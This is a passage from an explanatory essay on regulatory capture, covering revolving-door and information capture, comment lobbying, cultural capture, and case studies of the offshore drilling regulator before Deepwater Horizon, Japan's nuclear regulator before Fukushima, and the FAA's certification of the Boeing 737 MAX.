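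The right length for a cooling-off period is less clear. Emery and Faccio found that firms gained no contracts from hiring people who had been out of government for more than two years. That might suggest a two-year wait, but firms may have hired those people for unrelated reasons. De Chiara and Schwarz doubt that one length could suit every agency. They prefer a ban that depends on what the official reported, and they would make a cooling-off period depend on that too.

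Laws against bribery do little to stop patent examiners from favouring firms they hope to work for. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can report and an investigator can uncover. Tabakovic and Wollmann think an examiner who wants a job may just avoid annoying a prospective employer. Such leniency shows up across a million applications, but a prosecutor looking at any one of them would see only an examiner's decision to grant a patent.

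## Dependence on industry for information and outlook

A regulator who wants nothing from the firms he oversees may still side with them, because they supply much of what he knows about the industry. The CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative* points out that financial firms have more information than their clients or regulators, so regulators cannot do their work without frequent contact with the firms. It is hard to say objectively whether these relationships are essential or corrupting.

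### How true evidence can mislead

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the agency hides evidence from the legislature. A firm can also hide evidence from the agency, which may then make a bad decision in good faith.

Suppose a regulator thinks a new chemical is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and asks the manufacturer for three studies. A study of a dangerous chemical detects the harm 60 percent of the time, while a study of a safe one raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time. The manufacturer submits three studies that found no harm. If it ran only those three, the chance of getting three clean results was 0.9³, or about 73 percent, for a safe chemical and 0.4³, or about 6 percent, for a dangerous one. The regulator should now put the chance that the chemical is dangerous at

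0.064/(0.064 + 0.729) ≈ 8 percent.

But suppose the manufacturer ran ten studies and picked three clean ones. Ten studies of a safe chemical will almost certainly include at least three clean results, but so will ten studies of a dangerous one 83 percent of the time. The three studies are nearly worthless as evidence, and the chance that the chemical is dangerous is still about 45 percent. The studies are genuine and the regulator's arithmetic is correct, but he mistakenly assumed that the manufacturer had run no others.

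If a regulator knew that a manufacturer had withheld seven other studies of a chemical, he could demand them. If he only suspects that they exist, his problem is harder, because discounting every submission would penalize honest manufacturers. Somebody else could run independent studies, but the people exposed to the chemical have as much trouble paying for research as for lobbyists.

Regulators who depend on industry can also look captured when they aren't. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Nolan McCarty on complex policy, in which regulators pursuing the public interest make decisions that seem to favour industry because they need its specialized information. The public may still be better off than if the government had banned the activity or left it unregulated.

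### Who comments on proposed rules

Before an American agency issues a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments from anyone who sends them. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analyzed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments.

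Part of the reason may be that firms send more useful comments. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* summarizes research by Wagner, Barnes and Peters on 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules about toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials. An agency has to answer detailed comments to satisfy the courts. *Rulemaking in the Shade* explains that commenters can also put data on the record and later use it to challenge the rule in court. An agency therefore has reason to take a well-documented comment seriously even if it doubts the conclusion.

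Regulators' duty to consider everything allows what Wagner calls information capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes this as flooding regulators with complex material to get a favourable rule. It works partly because officials have limited time and use shortcuts when they have too much to read.

A large number of opposing comments doesn't seem to be enough to sway a regulator. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, proposed to exempt them from more state laws. It received over 2,700 letters, and the vast majority of those that were not form letters opposed the proposal. The OCC changed only some details and kept the core.

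Later research has looked at when lobbying works:

- Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that the groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention.
- *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, finds that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they mobilize more members of Congress. Those members disproportionately side with private interests, such as coalitions led by business.
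- Maraam Dwidar, whose work Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes, used text analysis across many rules and found that agencies respond most to coalitions of different kinds of organization.

The first two findings suggest that Congress can either restrain an interest group or help it, depending on which members get involved.

Groups can also lobby the White House office that reviews draft rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports a study by Haeder and Yackee, which found that rules attracting more lobbying were changed more extensively and that the process tended to favour business. The Center campaigns for stronger regulation, so its account is not neutral.

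None of this research shows that agencies gave in to bad arguments. If a manufacturer explains that nobody can install the required equipment by the deadline, and the agency extends the deadline, the comment process has worked as intended. Firms know more than most people about what a rule would cost them, so they would probably win more often even if the agency were perfectly impartial. Groups may also put more effort into the requests they expect agencies to grant.

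Studies of public comments on proposed rules can miss a lot of influence. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, its staff have spent months or years gathering information and drafting. A firm that persuaded them to leave something out at that stage has no need to ask for its removal in a public comment.

### Identity, status and relationships

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card, which she said broke California law. During the case, the OCC proposed a regulation that classified late fees as "interest". Under federal law, Citibank would then have to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business because they were favourable. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won.

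Kwak begins with this case because it is hard to classify. The OCC could have acted as it did without being bribed, and it had a respectable argument, since a bank that doesn't have to follow fifty sets of rules about fees may be able to offer cheaper credit. He thinks federal agencies often favoured banks in the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis partly because officials had come to see the world as bankers did. He calls this cultural capture, meaning bias toward an industry that comes from shared identity, status and contact rather than from payment.

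Identity matters because people trust those they regard as members of their own group. In experiments, participants gave more money to members of their own group even when the groups were arbitrary. Before 2010, no federal bank regulator had consumer protection as its main job, so few people joined one to protect consumers. In 2010, staff who were setting up a new consumer agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there mistook an employee of the institution's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

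**Status** can influence people even when it is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, participants offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Before the crisis, bankers had wealth and glamour, and several famous economists agreed with them. When banks wanted to use statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed, a regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between a crude old rule and a new theory backed by Nobel laureates, and it was not obviously foolish to defer to the laureates.

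It is awkward for regulators to act against people they see regularly. A study of supermarket cashiers found that their productivity depended on that of the colleagues who could see them working, but only if they often shared shifts. This pressure could favour anyone, including consumer groups, but industry visits regulators more often. Gary Gensler, who chaired the federal regulator of derivatives, said in 2011 that probably more than 90 percent of his agency's 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

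Most of Kwak's evidence comes from psychology and economics experiments rather than from regulators. Unlike a participant dividing a small sum of money, a bank regulator might have to defend a decision to a court or to Congress. Kwak also expects these influences to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency lacks the capacity to study it. That is also when the agency depends most on industry for facts, so it would be difficult to tell which kind of dependence had swayed it.

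*Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture as "social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviors" toward those of the regulated firms and push other viewpoints aside. The review found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms, which it reduces to five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. It also proposes 33 behavioural indicators that researchers could use to look for cultural capture.

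Looking for observable signs is better than guessing at motives. But anyone applying the definition must still say what an unbiased regulator would have believed. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's definition, it also does not require the industry to have acted intentionally.

### The alternating bank examinations

Comparing two regulators is usually difficult because they oversee different firms. In the United States, however, a 1994 law lets state and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks, at intervals of 12 or 18 months. The timing does not depend on how the bank is doing, and both use the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest.

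Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners rated the same bank 0.095 points worse on average than state examiners did, equivalent to one extra point in about one examination out of ten. Because ratings rarely change, this gap is about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and 45 percent of the upgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

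The true gap may be even wider, because some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners arrived, which would have made them look better than usual.

Banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated them much more severely than state examiners had. A one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between the two ratings was associated with a 40 percent increase in that likelihood. This suggests that the federal examiners had noticed real problems and weren't simply too harsh, though it doesn't prove that state leniency caused the trouble.

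Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the leniency. They found the strongest evidence for the first, that state examiners care more about the local economy. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by around 50 percent, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by around 20 percent.

The second explanation is a lack of skill or resources. States whose examiners had more experience were less lenient, as were states that spent a larger share of their budget on training, but these results were statistically weaker. The size of the budget and the number of examiners per bank made no clear difference.

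Agarwal and colleagues conclude that there is no support for the third explanation for leniency, corruption, in which they include the revolving door. Neither convictions of public officials nor a ranking of states' integrity laws predicted leniency, and fewer examiners in the lenient states went on to jobs in finance.

That conclusion seems a little too strong. They also use moves into finance to measure how good a state's examiners are. If such moves reflect both talent and favours, the result shows only that talent matters more. State and local spending per person, which they included as a possible sign of corruption, did predict leniency, although it could reflect many other things. State examiners were also about 30 percent more lenient, relative to federal ones, toward a bank one standard deviation larger than average. Large banks pay them higher fees, employ more local people and are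 harder to understand, so this fits all three explanations.

In the abstract of an earlier draft, Agarwal and colleagues said that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. The gap itself has been less controversial than its causes. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) takes the leniency of state examiners as given and uses the rotation to study the effects of strict supervision during the financial crisis.

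None of these tests measured whom the examiners identified with, admired or knew. A state examiner who goes easy on a bank during a recession may be protecting local jobs, as many residents would want. He may also have heard for years from bankers that what is good for the bank is good for the town. Both explanations would look like concern for the local economy in the data.

### Cultural capture and honest agreement

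Kwak (2013) recalls in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the hard part of writing about cultural capture was distinguishing it from ordinary ideology. Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that regulatory decisions are "always overdetermined", meaning they have more than enough possible causes. The OCC could have classified late fees as interest because it thought the statute required this, because it expected cheaper credit, or because its staff trusted bankers more than consumer groups. Asking the staff wouldn't show which explanation was right, since a culturally captured official sincerely believes he is serving the public.

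Detailed case studies can at least rule out some of the stronger accusations of capture. In *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, Heims (2023) traced how regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx and why they did not restrict it more tightly. Heims found elements of the revolving door, information overload and cultural capture, but none amounted to strong capture, and industry influence alone could not explain the decisions. In *The limits of regulatory capture*, a study of the mis-selling of payment protection insurance in Britain, Heims (2025) argues that people are too quick to blame capture when regulators fail.

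People who accuse an agency of capture may be biased too. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, uses 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that groups that lose a policy fight apply the "capture" label differently from groups that win.

Researchers could better test for cultural capture by checking whether officials respond to an argument or to the person making it. They could give regulators the same argument under a bank's name and under a consumer group's, or compare how one examiner rates banks whose managers he does and doesn't know. Cultural capture would be a poor explanation if the name made no difference. Even if it did, the regulator might have a good reason, because he may have found the bank's figures more reliable in the past. But if the bank had always chosen which figures to show him, he would have had little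 chance to discover that they were unreliable.

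## Three safety regulators before disasters: Deepwater Horizon, Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX

After a disaster, investigators can obtain emails, test results and testimony that a regulator and its industry normally keep private. The inquiries into the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes mainly blamed the companies but also criticized the regulators. The American offshore drilling agency collected oil revenue as well as regulating safety, the Japanese nuclear agency belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the American aviation agency relied on Boeing employees to check Boeing's work.

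### The offshore drilling regulator

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) puts the spill at about 4.9 million barrels.

The regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's income from the leases, issued drilling permits and enforced the safety rules. President Obama appointed a National Commission to investigate, and its co-chairs, Bob Graham and William Reilly, reported to Congress in January 2011. According to their *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (Graham and Reilly, 2011), politicians wanted lease revenue and companies wanted faster permits, and these pressures often combined to make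 safety a lower priority for the agency.

The clearest gap in the federal rules was that they did not specify how to run a negative pressure test or what counted as passing. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to check that the cement at the bottom is keeping oil and gas out. On the Deepwater Horizon, the test showed that the cement had failed, but the crew concluded that the well had passed.

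The industry had also resisted new rules. In June 2009 the MMS proposed requiring offshore operators to adopt formal safety management programs, which had been voluntary. In September BP replied that the voluntary programs were working well and that it did not support such extensive prescriptive rules. The agency had not finished the rule when the well blew out, and its successor issued the final version in October 2010. Sixteen months from proposal to final rule is not unusually long for a federal agency, so the delay alone is weak evidence that the industry got its way.

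Graham and Reilly also compared the industry's safety record with those of Britain, Norway, Canada and Australia. The United States had the highest reported rate of deaths per hour worked offshore but the lowest reported rate of injuries. Such a low injury rate was unlikely alongside such a high death rate, so the co-chairs concluded that companies were leaving many injuries out of their reports.

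None of this shows that the regulator caused the blowout. The National Commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, by Halliburton, which supplied the cement, and by Transocean, which owned the rig. A later federal investigation found no evidence that the MMS rules in force that day were a cause. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, argued in *Government Report on Deepwater Horizon Spill Fails to Recognize Its Own Responsibility* (2011) that this was too lenient on the government. The two positions are closer than they sound, because nobody thinks an existing rule made the crew misread the test, but a rule explaining how to read it might have prevented the mistake.

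### Gifts and old friends

In May 2010, the Interior Department's acting Inspector General released the most embarrassing evidence about the MMS, a report on the agency's inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. *Investigative Report* (Kendall, 2010) describes an office where accepting gifts from oil and gas companies had been normal, although federal rules limited gifts to $20 at a time and $50 a year from any one source. Inspectors went on hunting and fishing trips and shot skeet on teams that the companies sponsored, and two flew on a private plane to a college football game in Atlanta.

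One inspector told an oil company employee by email that he accepted gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway", meaning people he would not cite for violations. He later denied doing favours in return for gifts. Another inspector carried out four inspections of platforms run by a contractor, the Island Operating Company, while negotiating a job with the company, and then took the job. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

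The district manager said that almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with the people they inspected since childhood. These ties worried Kendall more than the gifts did. They are a textbook setting for cultural capture, but they fit the strict definition of capture badly because the companies did not arrange for inspectors and foremen to grow up together.

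The report is also limited as evidence about the spill. Gift-taking had fallen sharply after January 2007, when the agency fired a supervisor in New Orleans for accepting a gift from a drilling contractor. The National Commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, looked for a link between ethical lapses at the agency and the blowout, but his team found no evidence of one (blog post *Noteworthy Macondo finding that has received little attention*, offshoreenergy, 2011).

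### Did the agency follow the industry or the voters?

The political scientist Christopher Carrigan offers a different account of the MMS in *Captured by Disaster?* (2014). He argues that the agency put production first largely because the public and its elected representatives wanted it to. In Wallach's summary, Carrigan accepts that there was bribery and excessive gift-giving but denies that they explain the agency's priorities. When the MMS hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been closed to drilling, it was following a 2006 law in which Congress told it to lease the area.

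The politics of the time support him. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes how public opinion had moved toward more production before the spill, with "drill, baby, drill" as one side's slogan. Even Obama, who was on the other side, had proposed opening more of the coast to drilling three weeks before the blowout.

Research on mine safety supports the same conclusion. Mining regulators also tend to be lenient until an accident makes the news, and critics usually call this capture. Moss and Carpenter describe work by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer which found that political appointees affected enforcement beyond anything the industry did. In Wallach's summary, the leniency could be a pro-business policy that voters approved in an election. If so, replacing the president might change enforcement much more than hiring more upright inspectors, which would have very little effect.

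Carrigan's account explains some decisions better than others. Voters who wanted cheaper petrol had reason to favour leasing more of the Gulf, but no obvious reason to oppose a standard procedure for the negative pressure test, which would have delayed a well by hours at most. The federal law on offshore leasing also calls for development "subject to environmental safeguards", so the agency's instructions were never only to expand drilling.

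The agency may also have lacked the capacity to regulate deepwater drilling. Graham and Reilly report a chronic shortage of resources and technical expertise at the MMS while drilling moved into much deeper water. The Oil Spill Commission adds that years without a major crisis had made the government as complacent as the industry. Such an agency would write few demanding rules for deep wells even without pressure from companies or politicians. But the shortage is not entirely separate from political influence, since politicians chose the budget.

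### The split and the merger

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar broke up the MMS within a month of the blowout, arguing that its missions conflicted. By late 2011, one office collected the revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) handled leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) enforced safety rules.

The National Commission asked Congress for an independent safety agency led by a director with a fixed term that would not coincide with any one president's, and for industry fees to pay for regulation. Congress never created such an agency. BSEE existed by order of the Interior Secretary, so a later secretary could abolish it the same way.

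The new bureau brought in stricter rules on well control in 2016, loosened parts of them in 2019 and tightened some again in 2023, as the presidency changed hands. The GAO reported in 2016 that the bureau's internal restructuring had not dealt with long-standing weaknesses in its oversight. This pattern roughly fits Carrigan's account, because the split had separated the safety staff from the leasing staff but not from the politicians who appointed their directors.

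In April 2026 the government announced that it would reunite the two bureaus. In *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), the Interior Department promised better coordination with no loss of safety standards. The first Trump administration had considered a similar plan. Congress did not seem very concerned about the 2026 plan. Office of Rep. Huffman's *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026) reported that some members seemed unaware of it.

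Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on July 10. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* justifies the merger by saying that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, that their staff already shared buildings, and that the later safety rules remain in force. It also says the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Revenue collection stays separate to avoid the old conflict of interest.

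According to the order, reviews attributed the disaster to companies' operational failures rather than to the way the government had organized the MMS. This is right about the immediate causes, but it omits the National Commission's view that the agency's combined duties had created conflicts of interest and weakened safety oversight. The Commission wanted safety regulation separated from leasing as well as from revenue collection, because the industry's pressure was mostly about access and permits. The merger keeps safety regulation separate from revenue collection but recombines it with leasing, although the separation from leasing mattered more.

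There is still a respectable case for the merger. Agencies that combine regulation with other work tend to perform worse, but dividing work that needs close coordination can be worse still. People who approve a drilling plan and people who inspect the rig need to know many of the same things. But Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that former investigators of the old regulator warned that recombining the bureaus could harm safety oversight. The order gives the new agency's director nine months to settle its structure and a year to report on its safety program, so by late 2026 it was not yet clear who was right.

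### The nuclear regulator inside the industry ministry

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, most of which stood 10 metres above sea level. The water knocked out the plant's power and cooling, and three reactors melted down.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it, but NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guidelines and was supposed to check NISA's work.

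Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa to chair an independent commission on the Fukushima accident. The commission's July 2012 report called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The full report described the regulators as the industry's captives, and few other official inquiries have used the language of capture theory in their verdicts.

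According to the commission, NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions but did not order any. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used a forecast by government seismologists to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The company commissioned further study instead of building defences, and it gave NISA the figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

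NISA also had little legal power to make existing reactors meet new standards, a process called backfitting. When the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA asked the utilities to check their plants against them. The final report on Fukushima Daiichi was due in 2009, but TEPCO privately put it off until January 2016. When the earthquake struck, reactors 1 to 3 had received none of the reinforcement they needed.

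The utilities resisted partly because of construction costs and partly because they feared lawsuits. If a regulator admitted that existing plants needed to be stronger, local opponents could quote the admission in court, and judges might shut reactors down during the work. The utilities negotiated through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, and drew out discussions of new rules. NISA also worried about lawsuits, since it had approved the plants.

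The most striking episode concerned station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission decided that reactor designs did not need to allow for a long blackout, then asked the utilities to write the explanation of why this was safe. This is harder to excuse than relying on industry for facts, because the commission had already reached its conclusion.

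Staff also moved between the two sides. METI's career officials passed through NISA on their way to other posts in the ministry, so an official who was strict with the utilities might soon be working for the officials who promoted the industry. The Japanese call a retiring official's move to a company he used to oversee *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". A former head of METI's energy agency became an adviser to TEPCO two months before the accident and resigned soon after it. METI counted 68 former officials who had joined power companies over about 50 years. That is only one or two a year across the whole industry, so the rotation inside the ministry probably mattered more.

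### Was NISA serving TEPCO or its own ministry?

A rival explanation is that NISA served the government's energy policy, and the utilities benefited because they carried it out. In 2010 the government planned to get about half of Japan's electricity from nuclear power by 2030. A ministry with that goal had its own reason to avoid closing reactors for reinforcement, even without pressure from the utilities.

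One of the Diet commission's findings fits this explanation better than capture. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators required nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site, with measures such as portable pumps and batteries. They briefed NISA on these measures, but NISA did not tell the utilities, so TEPCO could not have lobbied against them. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

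Kurokawa suggested a third explanation in his introduction to the English version. He called the disaster "made in Japan" and attributed it to national habits such as deference to authority. Critics replied that this excused the people responsible. It also doesn't explain why other utilities with the same culture prepared better.

It is also uncertain how much difference a tougher regulator would have made. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. The majority reasoned that a sea wall built to the forecast would probably have failed, because the real tsunami was much larger than forecast and came from a wider front. One judge dissented, arguing that watertight rooms for the electrical equipment could have saved the plant.

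The evidence that industry pressed for delay and regulators allowed it is stronger in the Fukushima case than in the MMS case. The inquiry identified the rules at issue, the body that lobbied and the motive. It is harder to divide the blame between the utilities and a ministry that already agreed with them.

### Japan's new regulator

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the Environment Ministry. It can order old plants to meet new standards. The law also restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, a rule meant to end the old staff rotation.

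The Authority has been willing to make decisions that cost the utilities money. In 2019 it refused to extend a deadline for building emergency control facilities against terrorist attack, and a reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down the following March because its owner missed the deadline. In 2024 the Authority rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. By the end of that year, 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted.

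The Authority's independence from government policy is less secure. In 2022 former METI officials filled the top three posts in its secretariat. The next year parliament moved the limit on reactors' working lives from the law the Authority enforces to one that METI administers, a change that lets some reactors run for more than 60 years. The Authority's members voted four to one to accept the change. The dissenter, a geologist, objected that no new scientific finding had prompted it.

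In January 2026, TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart since the disaster. That month another utility, Chubu Electric, disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data to understate the hazard at its Hamaoka plant. The Authority suspended its review of the plant. It had learned of the problem from an outside tip, so even a more independent regulator can depend on the industry for its evidence.

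### Boeing employees as the regulator's inspectors

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

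Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. It wanted the new model to fly so much like the old one that pilots would need no simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines, which was buying hundreds of the planes, a discount of $1 million on each if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. The FAA's decision could therefore cost Boeing hundreds of millions of dollars.

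The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work, which means checking that a design meets the safety rules. Under the version in force from 2009, Boeing selected the employees and managed them, and about 1,500 people worked in its certification unit. The FAA office that oversaw them had around 45. These employees were agents with two principals, since they represented the FAA but Boeing paid their salaries and decided on their promotions. (Factories that choose and pay their own pollution auditors create the same problem, which economists have studied in an experiment in India.)

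Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the FAA could not afford enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and Boeing's engineers know its planes best. But the FAA delegated more as the MAX project went on. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

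In its first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. The Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not. The month Boeing approved the change, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

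In a September 2020 report, the staff of the House transportation committee found that Boeing had information it did not share. In a simulator in 2012, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the staff found no sign that any of them told the agency.

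The committee also described cases in which the FAA knew of a risk and still sided with Boeing. FAA specialists wanted a design change because they thought debris from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, but their managers accepted Boeing's argument that the change was impractical. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing prepared a software fix, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate.

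The committee blamed faulty engineering by Boeing and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. In 2019, a panel of aviation regulators from the United States and nine other jurisdictions also found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough, and saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certification staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the certification staff who responded said they had felt such pressure.

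An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, however, concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was an appropriate and effective way to certify planes. Congress had also pushed the FAA to delegate more, so delegation was not a favour to Boeing that the agency devised on its own. The president signed the most recent law encouraging this three weeks before the Lion Air crash. Members of both parties worried that slow certification would help Boeing's European rival, Airbus.

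Deception explains part of the FAA's failure. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. But deception can't explain the FAA's decisions about the rudder cable or about keeping the planes flying, because FAA managers knew about the danger in both cases.

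### The FAA takes powers back and returns some

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, after most other countries had done so, and let it fly again in November 2020 with redesigned software. The following month, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each employee who represents it at a manufacturer. The law also forbade manufacturers to interfere with these employees and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

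The FAA also took back the narrower power to issue airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Every new plane needs a certificate showing that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly, and Boeing's representatives had been issuing these.

This did not prevent another failure in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX flown by Alaska Airlines because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it. The head of the FAA told Congress that his agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on checking paperwork. In February 2024, a group of experts appointed under the 2020 law reported that some of Boeing's certification staff still feared retaliation for raising concerns.

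The FAA put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and capped production of the MAX. In September 2025 it began to let Boeing issue certificates for some planes again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. This also lets the FAA compare the planes from its own weeks with those from Boeing's. Alternating bank examinations allowed a similar comparison, though Boeing knows in advance whose week it is.

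### How the three cases do on the test of capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a definite account of the public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and an industry that intended and plausibly caused the shift. The public interest is easier to define here than it was for air fares, because nobody wanted a blowout, a meltdown or a crash. But the public also wanted cheap energy and affordable planes, so it matters whether particular precautions were worth their cost. Watertight generator rooms at Fukushima and a second sensor for MCAS, which the redesigned plane now uses, almost certainly were.

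Fukushima comes closest to passing the whole test. The utilities opposed backfitting for many years, for their own reasons, and the regulators repeatedly gave way. The main doubt is whether METI would have done much the same if the utilities hadn't asked.

The case for calling the FAA captured depends on whether deceiving a regulator counts as capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, repeated deception could count. FAA managers' decisions to overrule their own specialists in Boeing's favour are better evidence. Two or three such decisions on one aircraft suggest capture but don't show a consistent pattern across the agency.

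The MMS has the worst reputation of the three regulators, though the case that it was captured is probably the weakest. There is good evidence of improper gifts and industry pressure, but little that connects either to the missing rules that mattered at Macondo. Elected politicians' desire for production and the agency's lack of expertise could explain most of what it did.

If these agencies were captured, the capture was weak. No inquiry suggested that the public would have been safer without regulation of deep wells, reactors or airliners, and after each disaster the government tried to strengthen the regulator.

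### Regulators that had no disaster

All three cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they are a poor guide to whether closeness to industry causes disasters. If four out of five safety regulators were close to their industries and this closeness had no effect on safety, there would still be about a 51 percent chance (0.8³) that three randomly chosen disasters all involved such a regulator.

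The same regulatory arrangements can also exist without a disaster. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres. It had the same regulator, but its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. American passenger airlines had no fatal crashes in the nine years before the Lion Air crash, although Boeing's own employees had helped to certify many of their planes.

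These comparisons don't show that the regulators were blameless. Onagawa was safe because its utility had chosen to be careful, and regulators exist for the utilities that don't. Major accidents are also so rare that even a weak regulator can go decades without one. But the comparisons do mean that an inquiry that works backwards from a disaster will nearly always find a regulator that could have prevented it. Finding out whether a particular safeguard works requires comparing regulators that have it with regulators that don't.

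## Safeguards against capture and their record

Some safeguards are meant to make capture less tempting, such as cooling-off periods for officials, the separation of an agency's conflicting duties, and contracts that lower a firm's stakes. Others give the regulator better evidence, pay someone to speak for the public, or let outsiders check the regulator's decisions. The strongest evidence for any safeguard comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists and the pollution regulator tested a new audit system on a random half of the factories in two regions.

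### Paying auditors from a common pool

Under a 1996 order of Gujarat's High Court, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports the results to the plant and the Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, much as Boeing employed the people who certified its planes.

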